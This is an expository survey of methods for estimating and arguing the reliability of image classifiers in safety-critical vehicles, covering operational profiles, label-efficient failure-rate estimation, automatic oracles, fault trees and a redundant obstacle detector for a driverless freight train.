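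The team tested both methods on three digit networks with precomputed radii, drawing samples of 10 to 850 radii and repeating each draw 1,000 times. The log-normal method needed about 100 radii to identify the more robust of two networks reliably, and the assumption-free method needed at least 200. With too few radii, both methods usually gave overlapping intervals and seldom ranked the wrong network higher. But with fewer than 20 radii, the assumption-free method often ranked one of two equally robust networks above the other. Samples that small are unreliable because even with 20 radii, there is a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that none falls below the true 5% quantile, in which case the whole interval lies too high.

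The saving depends on the log-normal assumption, which the earlier study found to fail for most adversarially trained networks. An engineer worried about attacks might choose such a network. The reference value in the accuracy test was also only an estimate, calculated from 850 radii of the same networks without assuming a distribution. A safety claim would often need a much smaller σ. To put a 95% lower bound on the margin at σ = 0.001 without assuming a distribution, an engineer needs 2,995 images, each of which takes several proofs. Bosman, Münz and colleagues allowed up to an hour for each proof.

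A low quantile also leaves out the rest of the distribution. At σ = 0.05, Kielhöfer and colleagues gave the same robustness rating to the two networks whose robust accuracies at 0.04 were 40.4% and 71.9%. Someone could treat these networks as equals only if they expected tiny changes.

In *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, Levene and Harris (2026) likewise plot a curve of error against the level of random noise, mostly for regression but also for three small classifiers. At each level, they estimate a limit that the average error over the data set stays below with 95% probability. The curve shows where the error starts to climb, but the error on individual inputs can be much higher than the average.

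### How often each condition occurs

All these summaries depend on which inputs the assessor includes and how much weight each gets. Reliability engineers use the operational profile to make these choices. *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (2021) defines it as a probability distribution over the whole input domain that quantifies how people will use the software. The paper also distinguishes realistic adversarial examples from operational ones, which have high probability density under the profile. A stop sign half buried in snow is realistic, but it is not operational for a shuttle in a town where it never snows.

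Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, build the profile into the calculation. They divide the input space into small cells, estimate how robustly the classifier gives the correct label in each, and weight the cells by the profile. If *w*ᵢ is the probability that an input falls in cell *i*, and *r*ᵢ is the probability of a correct label there, the chance of misclassifying an input is

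failure rate = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ(1 − *r*ᵢ)

Suppose the shuttle's classifier keeps its correct label with probability 0.999 in clear weather and 0.95 in fog. If 10% of its images show fog, the failure rate is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.59%. In a season with 40% fog, the same model's failure rate is 0.6 × 0.001 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 2.06%, which is more than three times as high.

Which of two classifiers is better can also depend on the profile. A second classifier with probabilities of 0.995 in clear weather and 0.97 in fog would fail on 0.75% of images if 10% show fog, and on 1.5% if 40% do. It is worse than the first classifier at 10% fog and better at 40%, and the two tie when one image in six shows fog. The second classifier would score higher on a benchmark that weights both conditions equally, even though it is the worse choice for a town with 10% fog.

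Quantiles can change more abruptly. Suppose the radii are about 0.03 for clear images and 0.005 for foggy ones. If 4% of the images are foggy, the margin at σ = 0.05 is about 0.03, because the foggy images fall within the tolerated share. If 10% are foggy, the margin drops to about 0.005.

A model-level figure from before release therefore holds only for that model under the assumed profile. If the profile changes, the team can still combine the separate results for clear weather and fog using new weights. If the operator tolerates a failure rate of 1%, the first classifier meets the limit as long as fog appears in no more than about 18% of images. This calculation assumes that the fog resembles the fog in the test. If the fog becomes denser, the team has to measure the fog figure of 0.95 again.

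## How can the failure rate in service be estimated without labels?

Measuring the fog figure again requires foggy images labeled with their correct class, but a shuttle in service records images without labels. Accuracy measured before release is a poor substitute. *Operational Accuracy Assessment of CNN-Based Image Classifiers* (Guerriero, 2022) cites experiments in which the accuracy of many models dropped by up to 15% on completely new data. (CNN stands for convolutional neural network, the usual design for images.) An operator can reuse the labels of similar older images, pay people to label some of the new ones, or look for signs of error that don't require labels.

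All these methods estimate the probability that the classifier mislabels the next input. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues) treats this as an extension of the probability of failure on demand, the chance that a system fails when it is needed. The definition assumes that successive inputs are independent, but video frames are not. At 30 frames a second, a six-second approach produces 180 images of the same stop sign, and a classifier that misreads one will probably misread many. The shuttle's team could use one image per approach to keep the inputs roughly independent.

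### Adding up the errors cell by cell

The failure-rate formula from the previous section, Σᵢ *w*ᵢ(1 − *r*ᵢ), needs a weight and an error probability for every small cell of the input space. Zhao and colleagues estimate the weights from unlabelled data and the error probabilities from old labels. They demonstrate this on a challenge from Siemens Mobility, in which each input is a point in a square with sides of length 1. A network sorts the points into two classes, which could stand for red and green traffic lights.

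An old label can be applied to a whole cell only if every input in the cell has the same correct class. Zhao and colleagues rely on an earlier finding that, in real image collections, images of different classes are always at least some minimum distance apart. In the challenge data this minimum was 0.004013, so they divided the square into 250 × 250 cells with sides of 0.004. More data can only lower the minimum. In a denser synthetic data set it was 0.002001, which required four times as many cells.

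To estimate the weights, they place a smooth bump over every recorded input and add up the bumps. For inputs that consist of a single number, this kernel density estimate is

density(*x*) = (1/*nh*) Σⱼ *K*((*x* − *X*ⱼ)/*h*)

where *X*₁ to *X*ₙ are the recorded inputs, *K* is the shape of the bump and *h* its width. A cell's weight is the density at its centre times its area. In the challenge, a density of 2 gives a weight of 2 × 0.000016, or 0.000032. The calculation needs no labels, so an operator can update the weights from live images as the weather changes.

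To estimate a cell's error probability, *e*ᵢ = 1 − *r*ᵢ, Zhao and colleagues draw random points in the cell and count how often the network's output differs from the cell's class, which they take from labelled data in the cell. If the labels conflict, they count the whole cell as wrong. If the cell has no labelled data, they use the network's most common output there as the class, so a cell in which the network is always wrong counts as free of errors. They exclude this case by assuming that the network does better than random guessing in every cell, but nobody can check that assumption without labels.

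The last step combines the cells:

estimate = Σᵢ E[*w*ᵢ] E[*e*ᵢ]

variance = Σᵢ (E[*e*ᵢ]² V[*w*ᵢ] + E[*w*ᵢ]² V[*e*ᵢ] + V[*w*ᵢ] V[*e*ᵢ])

upper bound = estimate + *z* √variance

E and V are the mean and variance of each estimated quantity, and *z* is 1.96 for 97.5% confidence. The variance formula assumes all the weights and error probabilities are independent. In the challenge, however, the bumps were 0.2 wide, or 50 cells, so neighbouring weights come from almost the same data and tend to have similar errors. The formula therefore probably understates the variance.

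| Data | Error on test set | Average cell error, unweighted | Estimated failure rate | Published upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.489% | 0.490% |
| Sparse synthetic points | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.829% | 0.832% |
| Dense synthetic points | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.525% | 0.525% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 2.35% | 10.7% | 3.7% | none |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 8.53% | 23.8% | 23.4% | none |

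The published bounds match the formula only if the column labelled "variance" contains standard deviations. If it contains variances, the calculation omitted the square root, and correcting this raises the bound for the challenge from 0.49% to 0.88%.

Both bounds are far below the 1.80% error on the test set. If the data follow the operational profile, as the model assumes, the test error estimates the same failure rate, so a valid upper bound should rarely be this much lower unless the test set is very small. Zhao and colleagues attribute the low figures to the robustness of these networks. The rule for empty cells may also be responsible, because it hides any error that fills a whole cell. The gap is widest for the sparse data, which would fit this explanation.

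### Why images are harder

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of values in an input. Dividing each of the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit into just two ranges gives 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, cells. Zhao and colleagues therefore used an autoencoder to compress each digit image into eight numbers and each photograph into 16. They divided this compressed space into cells and tested only the most frequent ones. Testing one cell took 0.43 seconds for digits and 6.74 seconds for photographs, so testing the 170,000 digit cells one after another would take about 20 hours, and the 23,000 photograph cells about 43 hours.

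Compression makes the weights easier to estimate, but it does not reduce the number of regions that need testing, because noise still changes the pixels. Errors within a region can also be so rare that random sampling hardly ever finds one. Multilevel splitting helps by estimating the chance that random noise moves an input one stage closer to an error, then the chance of reaching the next stage from there, and multiplying the results. For example, a probability of one in a million can be split into six stages with a probability of one in ten each. With 1,000 samples per stage, this takes 6,000 runs of the network, whereas plain sampling takes on the order of a million.

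The image estimates in the table exceed the test errors because they include noisy neighbours of each image, which these networks often misclassified. The model assumes that inputs are spread evenly within each region. If real images contain less noise than this assumption implies, the estimated failure rate of 23.4% is too high.

Zhao and colleagues also suggest testing cells until they account for, say, 99% of the total weight and assuming that the classifier is always wrong in the rest. The estimated failure rate then cannot be lower than 1%. To support a claim of one failure in 1,000, the tested cells would have to hold at least 99.9% of the weight.

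Dong and colleagues instead test a random sample of small regions around recorded images and take the weighted average, Σ *w*ᵢ*e*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ. Their margin of error covers only the choice of sample, because they treat errors in each *w*ᵢ and *e*ᵢ as negligible. The weighting can also count common conditions twice. Suppose 90 of 100 recorded images are clear and 10 are foggy, and the foggy images have one ninth of the density. Clear images are already nine times as common in the sample, and the formula also gives each one nine times the weight, so foggy images get 1.2% of the total weight instead of 10%. With the previous section's error rates of 0.1% in clear weather and 5% in fog, the estimate would be 0.16% instead of 0.59%.

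Zhao and colleagues recommend adding a detector for sudden changes so that the updated weights don't average old and new conditions. Even with up-to-date weights, the model is no longer valid when the shuttle encounters cells without labelled data, or when the correct class of familiar images changes.

### Labelling a random sample

People can label live images after the event, and a random sample of these labels gives an estimate that does not depend on cells. If the classifier is wrong on a share *p* of all images, the share of errors in a random sample of *n* has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). To get a standard error of 0.1 percentage points around a failure rate of 1%, the team needs

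*n* = *p*(1 − *p*)/SE² = 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.001² = 9,900 labels

The 95% confidence interval then runs from about 0.8% to 1.2%. At five seconds an image, one person would need almost 14 hours to label the sample. If the shuttle makes 100 approaches a day and the team takes one image per approach, collecting the images takes 99 days, and the season changes in that time. With only 200 labels, the standard error would be 0.7 percentage points, and the team would have a 13% chance of finding no errors.

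Rarer failures need larger samples. Estimating a failure rate of 0.1% with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points, the same relative precision, takes 99,900 labels.

The estimate is valid under any distribution shift that occurs during sampling, because the sample includes shifted images in proportion to their frequency. It assumes that later images will resemble those from the sampling period and that the human labels are right. Suppose the annotators mislabel 0.5% of images at random and the classifier is wrong on 1%. With two classes, the labels and the classifier disagree on about 1.49% of images, and labelling more images doesn't correct this overestimate.

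### Labelling the likely errors first

Most of the 9,900 labels would only confirm that the classifier was right. The team can find more errors with the same effort by choosing suspicious images more often. The share of errors among the chosen images is then higher than the failure rate in service, so the team has to correct for how it chose them.

Suppose the shuttle recorded 1,000 images. The classifier had low confidence on 100 of them and mislabelled 20, and it mislabelled nine of the other 900. The true failure rate is 2.9%. If the team makes 100 random draws, half of them from each group, it finds about 10 errors in the first group and on average half an error in the second, which suggests a failure rate of 10.5%. The Hansen–Hurwitz correction divides each error by the probability of drawing that image:

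estimate = (1/*n*) Σ *y*ᵢ/(*Nq*ᵢ)

*N* is the number of recorded images, *q*ᵢ is the chance that a single draw picks image *i*, and *y*ᵢ is 1 if the classifier was wrong and 0 otherwise. An error counts as 0.2 on a low-confidence image, where *q*ᵢ is 0.5/100, and as 1.8 on any other image, where *q*ᵢ is 0.5/900. The expected total is 10 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.8 = 2.9, and dividing by the 100 draws gives the correct 2.9%.

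The weighting also reduces the standard error in this example, from 1.7 percentage points for plain random sampling to 1.4. The reduction depends on low confidence predicting errors well. If all 29 errors were among the 900 confident predictions, the corrected estimate would still be right on average, but its standard error would rise to 2.3 points.

Guerriero's version, DeepEST, selects images by low confidence, by distance from the training data, or by both. It measures distance by comparing the outputs of the network's last activation layer for an image with those for the training images. Each selection uses weights based on these criteria with a probability of 80% and is otherwise random, so that DeepEST also reaches images that look harmless. It updates the selection probabilities as people label the images and corrects the estimate accordingly.

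Guerriero tested it on nine networks with 200 labels each and repeated each test 30 times. The next table compares random sampling with the version that combines confidence and distance. The typical error is the square root of the published mean squared error, in percentage points.

| Network | Errors found, random | Errors found, weighted | Typical error of estimate, random | Typical error of estimate, weighted |
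|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 14 | 48 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 42 | 65 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 67 | 135 | 2.4 | 6.7 |
| Digits, with 2 and 7 swapped in training | 51 | 77 | 2.9 | 5.5 |

Weighted sampling always found more errors, and the misclassified images are useful for retraining. It estimated accuracy better on only four of the nine networks, and Guerriero found no statistically significant difference between the two methods overall. None of the networks had a failure rate near 1%, and even the most accurate one misclassified about 11 of 200 images, so the experiments don't show how much labelling weighted sampling would save on a classifier good enough for the shuttle.

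In the last row, Guerriero trained the digit network from the first row with the labels of 2 and 7 swapped, to imitate a mismatch between training and operation. The network's wrong answers then tend to have high confidence, and the images look familiar, so weighted sampling rarely selects them. When it does, each error gets a large weight, which makes the estimate less precise. Random sampling also became less precise, but mainly because the failure rate had risen to about 25%.

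Cross-entropy sampling, an older method, is meant to pick a sample whose pattern of neuron outputs matches that of all the live images. It was more accurate than random sampling on the three digit-recognition networks with swapped labels. But on one CIFAR-100 network, its typical error was 9.1 percentage points, compared with 3.1 for random sampling.

### Replacing people with an automatic oracle

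In software testing, an oracle is anything that can decide whether an output is correct. *Assessing operational accuracy of CNN-based image classifiers using an oracle surrogate* (Guerriero, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) presents an imperfect automatic oracle called ICOS (Image Classification Oracle Surrogate). ICOS applies three sets of rules in turn and reports a failure as soon as the classifier's label breaks a rule.

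People write the first set of rules from their knowledge of the setting. For example, if a camera points at a garden, "airplane" cannot be the right label. A decision-tree algorithm derives the second set from the training images by finding pixel patterns that nearly always belong to one class. Another algorithm derives the third set from labelled validation images by learning which patterns in the network's class scores accompany correct answers. The estimated accuracy is the share of images that break no rule.

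This estimate can be close even when many individual verdicts are wrong. If ICOS catches a share *c* of the wrong labels and falsely rejects a share *a* of the right ones, then

estimated failure rate = *cp* + *a*(1 − *p*)

which equals the true rate *p* when the missed errors and the false alarms cancel out.

Guerriero and colleagues compared ICOS with a majority vote among three networks and with SelfChecker, which checks whether a network's hidden layers are consistent with its final output. The table gives their results for each image collection, averaged over three networks. The first figure is the share of wrong labels caught, and the second is the share of right labels rejected.

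| Images | ICOS | Majority vote | SelfChecker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 77% / 0.8% | 42% / 0.4% | 79% / 5.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 66% / 25% | 40% / 3.7% | 81% / 29% |
| ImageNet, ten classes | 81% / 40% | 36% / 4.6% | 83% / 35% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80% / 25% | 35% / 2.7% | 88% / 25% |

The digit networks mislabelled about 4% of the images. With these average rates, ICOS would estimate 3.8%, the majority vote 2.1% and SelfChecker 8.0%. SelfChecker catches slightly more errors, but its false alarms far outnumber the errors it misses.

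The cancellation depends on the failure rate. With ICOS's average rates for CIFAR-10, doubling the true failure rate from 20% to 40% would raise the estimate only from 33% to 41%. An operator who knows *c* and *a* from labelled tests can correct for this by calculating *p* = (alarm rate − *a*)/(*c* − *a*), but a distribution shift can also change *c* and *a*.

The experiments also gave ICOS part of the ground truth, which few applications could do. They assumed that each image comes from a source that reveals which group its class belongs to, such as the digits 2 and 5. For the digits, the two automatic sets of rules accounted for only 13% of all errors, so most of the 77% came from this information. For the shuttle, which has only two classes, revealing the group would reveal the answer. The shuttle's stored map could support a weaker rule that catches a missed sign at a mapped junction,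 but not at temporary roadworks.

In the swapped-label tests, ICOS's performance depended on these groups. When 2 and 7 were in different groups, ICOS detected the errors caused by swapping their labels, and its estimate was better than SelfChecker's. When the network confused 6 and 8, which were in the same group, both methods did equally badly, because information learned from the training data cannot correct a mistake in that data.

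Guerriero's thesis also describes PAOC, an oracle that needs no hand-written rules. It groups similar classes automatically, then uses one network to predict an image's group and another to choose a class within it. It reports a failure if either prediction contradicts the classifier's. Its estimates on nine networks did not differ significantly from those of ICOS, but it was not robust to swapped labels, because its networks learned from the same data.

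### Confidence scores and shift detectors

The easiest way to estimate the failure rate without labels is to subtract the classifier's average confidence from 1. If the classifier has a confidence of 0.99 on 900 images and 0.80 on 100, the average is 0.971, which suggests a failure rate of 2.9%. This is correct only if the classifier is well calibrated on the live images. Suppose that in fog its confidence averages 0.95 but only 80% of its predictions are right. The estimated failure rate for foggy images is then 5%, a quarter of the true rate of 20%.

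A variant uses a confidence threshold instead, set from the labelled test images. If the classifier mislabels 3% of these images, the team sets the threshold so that 3% of them score below it. If 8% of live images later score below it, the estimated failure rate is 8%. The method tolerates badly scaled scores, but it still assumes that the ratio of low scores to errors stays the same. An attack that produces wrong labels with high confidence breaks this assumption and can reduce the estimate.

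Shift detectors compare live inputs or outputs with those from testing and raise an alarm when the difference is too large to be explained by chance. But the size of a shift does not determine how much accuracy falls. A new camera that makes every image slightly brighter may change no labels, while a few signs with stickers on them barely affect the overall statistics, even if the classifier misreads them. To predict accuracy from a shift, the team has to assume what kind of shift it is.

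One common assumption is that only the mix of classes has changed. Suppose that in testing the classifier answered "stop sign" on 98% of images with a sign and 1% of images without. In service it gives this answer on 10.8% of images. If π is the share of images that contain a sign, then

0.98π + 0.01(1 − π) = 0.108

so π is about 10.1%, and the failure rate is 0.101 × 0.02 + 0.899 × 0.01, or 1.1%. But suppose that fog makes the classifier miss half of all signs and that 20% of images contain one. It then answers "stop sign" on 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.01, which is also 10.8% of images. In that case the true failure rate is 10.8%, almost ten times the estimate.

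More information about the images would help to distinguish these two cases, but other cases look identical. Suppose 5% of the live images show a plain red disc, and the classifier answers "no stop sign" to all of them. If the discs are advertisements, these answers are right. If the town has begun to use the discs as temporary stop signs, the answers are all wrong, and the failure rate is five percentage points higher. The images, the scores and the old labels are the same either way, so any method that uses only these gives the same estimate, and someone has to find out what the discs mean to determine which failure rate is correct.

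### Using cheap estimates to decide when to label

Guerriero proposes running an automatic oracle continuously to estimate accuracy, and asking people for labels only when the estimate falls. In a simulation with handwritten digits, the oracle, ICOS, assessed 1,000 new images in each of eight rounds. If its estimate was more than five percentage points below the network's accuracy before release, people labelled a random 500 of the images and the team retrained the network.

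In the first three rounds, the true accuracy was between 83% and 84.1%, and ICOS raised no alarm. In the fourth round, Guerriero swapped the labels 2 and 7 in the operational data. True accuracy fell to 69.6%, and ICOS raised an alarm with an estimate of 68.5%, close to the 68.4% estimated from human labels. ICOS also raised alarms in the next two rounds. In the seventh round, it raised another alarm with an estimate of 74.1%, although the true accuracy had recovered to 83.8%. The estimate from human labels was 82.4%, which showed that the alarm was false. The scheme used 2,000 labels, half as many as labelling in every round would have required.

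The simulated shift was easy for ICOS to detect because 2 and 7 were in different groups. A swap of 6 and 8 might not have triggered any labelling. The alarm threshold would also be far too high for the shuttle, whose failure rate could rise from 1% to almost 6% before anybody labelled an image.

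## When is the surrounding system robust, and how is that shown?

A shuttle whose classifier mislabels 1% of its images can be safer than one whose classifier mislabels 0.1%, because safety also depends on what the shuttle does with each label, what else it can check the label against, how fast the brakes respond and whether somebody on board can take over. Zhao treats safety as a property of the whole system and considers it misleading to discuss the safety of a model on its own, because that leaves out redundancy, fallbacks and human oversight.

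### What counts as one failure?

Safety engineers mainly use two measures of how often a system fails. The failure rate is the number of failures per unit of time, and it suits systems that control something continuously, such as flight control software. The probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that a system fails when it has to act, suits systems like the emergency shutdown of a nuclear plant, which may sit idle for years. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, apply the second measure to classifiers. For a classifier, it is the total probability, under the operational profile, of the inputs that get a wrong label. The cell-based model in the previous section estimates much the same quantity. (Studies of classifiers often call this share a failure rate too, but in safety engineering that term usually implies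 a unit of time.)

If the demands arrive at a known rate, one measure converts into the other:

failures per hour = demands per hour × pfd

The shuttle approaches a stop sign 100 times in a ten-hour day, or ten times an hour. If it fails to stop on one approach in 10,000, its failure rate is 0.001 per hour, or one failure every 100 days.

The probability of failure on demand depends on what counts as a demand. Zhao and colleagues suggest treating each camera image as one, but the shuttle fails only if it doesn't brake in time. In the four seconds between a sign becoming legible and the last moment to brake, the classifier sees about 120 images of it. If the shuttle brakes as soon as one image is labelled "stop sign", the other 119 labels can be wrong without causing a failure. But if even 0.1% of images without a sign also get that label, the shuttle will brake unnecessarily about every 33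 seconds. The designers might therefore require the label on five images in a row. This rule would change the probability of failure on demand even if the classifier's labels stayed the same.

### Dividing a target among components

Dong and colleagues describe how to derive a target for the classifier from the target for the whole system. The system target can come from a principle such as "globally at least equivalent", under which the new system must be no more dangerous than the people or machines it replaces. A hazard study then identifies what could go wrong with each function and what the consequences would be. Finally, a fault tree traces each dangerous event back to combinations of component failures. If any one failure is enough to cause the event, engineers add the failure probabilities, which is accurate when they are small. If several failures must occur together, engineers multiply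 the probabilities, provided the failures are independent.

Suppose the operator accepts one failure to stop in 100,000 approaches, or ten in a million. The team allots two in a million to the brakes and two in a million to labels that arrive too late. That leaves six in a million for signs that the shuttle does not recognise. Such a failure requires the classifier to miss the sign and the map check to miss it as well. If the map lacks one sign in 500, the classifier may miss 0.003 of all signs, because

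0.003 × 0.002 = 0.000006

The classifier's target is therefore 0.3% of approaches, which is 300 times as lenient as the target for the shuttle.

The classifier's target is that lenient only because multiplying the two failure rates assumes that the map and the classifier fail independently. The signs missing from the map are probably temporary ones at roadworks, which tend to be dirty, tilted or half hidden by machinery. If the classifier misses 5% of those, both checks fail on 0.002 × 0.05 of all approaches, or 100 in a million. That is almost 17 times the allowance, even if the classifier meets its 0.3% target on average.

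The team also has to translate the target into settings for the model-level and input-level tests. According to Zhao, the distribution of test inputs should reflect the system's operational profile, an error in the test should correspond to a failure of the system, and the size of the perturbations should follow from the system's specification. For the shuttle, the model-level test would weight clear weather and fog by how often they occur on its route. The input-level test would add as much noise as rain of up to 5 mm an hour produces in the shuttle's camera. It would count a change from "stop sign" to "no stop sign" as dangerous, and count the reverse change towards a separate limit on needless braking.

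There is no general method for making these choices, and Zhao says the field still lacks complete worked cases. The uncertainty of each estimate must also carry over to the final claim. If the team is 95% confident in its limit for the classifier and 95% confident in its limit for the map, it can claim only 90% confidence that both limits hold, unless it knows how the two estimates are related.

### When does it help to withhold a label?

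A monitor reduces the number of wrong labels that reach the brakes by withholding doubtful ones. Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues, in *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, describe the effect with a few quantities. A classifier has accuracy α and error probability ε, which add up to 1. The monitor withholds a share φ of all labels, of which φₘ would have been wrong and φ꜀ right:

remaining errors = ε − φₘ

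remaining correct labels = α − φ꜀

The snow monitor from an earlier section withheld the labels of 100 images out of 1,000, and 30 of those labels were wrong. Here ε is 4.8%, φₘ is 3% and φ꜀ is 7%, so 1.8% of all images still have a wrong label and 88.2% still have a correct one. The monitor withholds labels without correcting them, so the rest of the system must handle the 10% of images left without a label, including the 7% that the classifier had labelled correctly.

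Whether that is an improvement depends on the fallback. Suppose a wrong label causes an injury with probability *h*ₑ, and the fallback, an emergency stop, does so with probability *h*ₛ. The monitor reduces the total risk if the harm from the stops is smaller than the harm from the errors they prevent:

φ*h*ₛ < φₘ*h*ₑ, or *h*ₛ/*h*ₑ < φₘ/φ

Zoppi and colleagues recommend φₘ/φ, the share of withheld labels that were wrong, as one measure of such a monitor. In the snow example it is 30%. If one wrong label in 100 injures somebody, the monitor is worthwhile only if fewer than three emergency stops in 1,000 injure somebody. A monitor with many false alarms therefore needs a fallback that very rarely injures anyone. The monitor in the snow example would also withhold every label on a snowy day, so the shuttle could not run.

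Railways suit this approach well. Zoppi and colleagues explain that components of a railway system exchange messages in fixed cycles, and that the system treats several cycles in a row without a message as a malfunction and goes into a safe state. A road vehicle can often brake, use its map or alert a driver. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so it needs some other way to keep flying when a label is missing.

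A fallback can also have several steps. *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning et al., 2023) outlines a driverless train that slows down when its position is uncertain or it detects an obstacle, and returns to normal operation when the problem has passed. If the train loses a vital function, it stops, and a person takes control remotely or boards the train to drive it.

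### An argument for a driverless freight train

In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) worked through a complete system calculation for an unstaffed freight train that travels on open track at up to 120 km/h. The dangerous event is that the detection system reports "no obstacle" when there is one.

Peleska and colleagues set the tolerable rate of this event at 10⁻⁷ per hour, or once in ten million hours. They took the figure from earlier research because the European railway standards did not yet cover trains of this kind. The rate corresponds to SIL-3, the second-highest of four safety integrity levels. They did not require the highest level because a collision with a freight train endangers fewer people than one with a passenger train. They add that this reasoning may not apply to trains carrying dangerous goods, on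 which they would put a driver.

The system has three modules, each with two channels. Each channel has its own camera, processor board and power supply. In each module, one channel analyses the images with a neural network and the other preferably with conventional image processing. A component called a voter compares the two results and reports an obstacle if either channel does. Another voter compares the modules' results and brakes the train as soon as they disagree. Assuming the voters work correctly, the train therefore continues towards an obstacle only if all six channels miss it.

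The calculation takes three steps:

1. Each channel misses 4% of obstacles. If the two channels in a module fail independently, the module misses 0.04², or 0.16%.
2. If the three modules also fail independently, all of them miss the same obstacle with probability 0.0016³, or about 4 in a billion.
3. The train meets an obstacle or badly degraded images twice a day, which is once every 12 hours. The hazard rate is therefore 0.0016³/12, or 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

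That is almost 300 times better than the target. A single module would have a rate of 0.0016/12, or 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, which is more than 1,000 times too high. (The original paper gives 6 × 10⁻⁵ for this figure. Peleska and colleagues, an overlapping team, give the higher value in their report of December 2023, and reach the same conclusion about the full system.)

The 4% is an assumption. Gleirscher and colleagues took published results to suggest that neither kind of channel was yet below 2%. To measure the figure for a real network, they propose sorting the images it recognises as obstacles into classes, each made up of images that it handles in the same way, and then drawing random obstacle images until every class has appeared. With ten equally common classes, this takes about 29 draws on average. Enough extra draws should also reveal any further class of obstacles that the network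 always misses. But rare failures still take many draws to find. If a class accounts for one obstacle in 10,000, about 30,000 draws are needed for a 95% chance of seeing it.

However, the conclusion depends little on the channel error. If every channel missed one obstacle in ten, the same calculation would give 0.1⁶/12, or 8 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which still meets the target. Six poor detectors pass because the calculation multiplies their error rates, so the safety argument depends mainly on the channels failing independently.

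### What if the channels fail together?

A common-cause failure is one in which a single condition disables several components at once. Suppose two channels each miss 1% of obstacles. If they fail independently, both miss the same obstacle 0.01% of the time. Now suppose that fog is present 10% of the time, and that each channel misses 8.2% of obstacles in fog and 0.2% otherwise. The average is still 1%, since 0.1 × 8.2% + 0.9 × 0.2% = 1%. But both channels now miss the same obstacle with probability

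0.1 × 0.082² + 0.9 × 0.002² ≈ 0.00068

or about 0.068%, nearly seven times as often. No channel has any influence on the other in this example. They fail together because they find the same conditions difficult. In general, if *p* is the chance that one channel misses an obstacle in given conditions, two similar channels both miss it with probability

(average of *p*)² + variance of *p*

Multiplying the average error rates gives only the first term.

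The effect grows with the number of channels. Suppose each of the train's six channels misses 31% of obstacles in fog and 1% otherwise. The average is still 4%, as in the study, but the hazard rate rises to about 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, 74 times the tolerable rate and more than 20,000 times the published result.

Gleirscher and colleagues recognise that fog, snow and sandstorms can affect all the cameras. They leave these conditions out of the independence claim because they expect at least one channel to detect the problem and trigger an emergency stop. Thick fog, for example, produces a series of identical images without visible shapes, which a channel can check for. In the invented fog example, this check would have to stop the train in nearly 99% of foggy encounters with an obstacle to bring the rate down to 10⁻⁷. Thin fog is harder to detect this way because it can leave enough shapes visible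 to pass the check and still hide a person on the track.

For the remaining conditions, Peleska and colleagues propose a statistical test of independence. An algorithm identifies the pixels each channel relied on, and a chi-squared test then checks whether the two sets of pixels are related. In their example, one channel recognises a vehicle by its wheels and another by its radiator grille. They infer that the channels' errors are independent too, but this does not follow, because snow on a parked car can cover both the wheels and the grille. A more direct test would be to show both channels the same obstacles and count how often they miss the same one. That is feasible for two channels with an expected joint error of 0.16%, but not for six with an expected joint error of 4 in a billion.

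Another difficulty, which Gleirscher and colleagues point out themselves, is that the railway safety standard EN 50129 accepts redundancy as a defence only against random hardware faults. Redundancy works against these faults because two circuit boards rarely fail at the same time, but it does not help when two programs share a design error, because both fail on the same input. The standard makes no provision for errors caused by imperfect training.

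Zhao and colleagues consider how to divide a reliability target between dependent channels an open problem, because a difficult input is likely to make both fail. One possible remedy is to combine channels with different weaknesses. If the second channel in the two-channel example were a radar that missed 1% of obstacles in both fog and clear air, the joint error would fall back to 0.01%. Peleska and colleagues also recommend mixing technologies, and state that no available technology is precise and reliable enough to detect obstacles alone. That statement fits poorly with their own calculation, in which six camera channels are enough.

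### Failures that no altered image reveals

The input tests in the earlier sections change only the image, but a hardware fault can alter a label even if the image is perfect. Heat, ageing, radiation or a low supply voltage can flip bits in stored numbers while the network is running. In a 16-bit number, flipping the lowest bit changes the value by one step, while flipping the second-highest changes it by 16,384 steps.

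*RAPID-DNN* (Debnath, Guha and colleagues, 2026) simulated these flips in five well-known image networks whose layers were split between two types of chip. The team first corrupted one layer at a time, at random positions, to find the layers where flips reduced accuracy most. A program then searched for ways to divide the layers that kept delay, energy use and the expected loss of accuracy low. Under random flips, networks divided this way were on average 9.81 percentage points more accurate than those divided by a method that ignores faults, but they took 2.38% longer and used 3.34% more energy.

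The experiment shows that two installations of a network with the same weights can differ considerably in robustness. The team chose the probability of a flip, so the results don't indicate how often a real shuttle would suffer from such faults. The simulation also left out permanent damage and deliberate attacks on the hardware. An operator would need measured fault rates for its own chips to enter a figure in the fault tree.

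A correct label can also come too late. In *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices*, Swami (2026) ran one image network on an embedded computer, once on its graphics processor and once on its general-purpose processor, while other programs kept the computer busy. The time limit was 100 milliseconds per image. The table gives the delays on the general-purpose processor.

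| Other work on the computer | Average delay | Delay that 1% of outputs exceed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5 ms | 18.6 ms |
| Processor load of 25% | 33.4 ms | 111.4 ms |
| Processor load of 75% | 73.7 ms | 122.1 ms |
| Processor, memory, disk and Bluetooth together | 104.0 ms | 165.1 ms |

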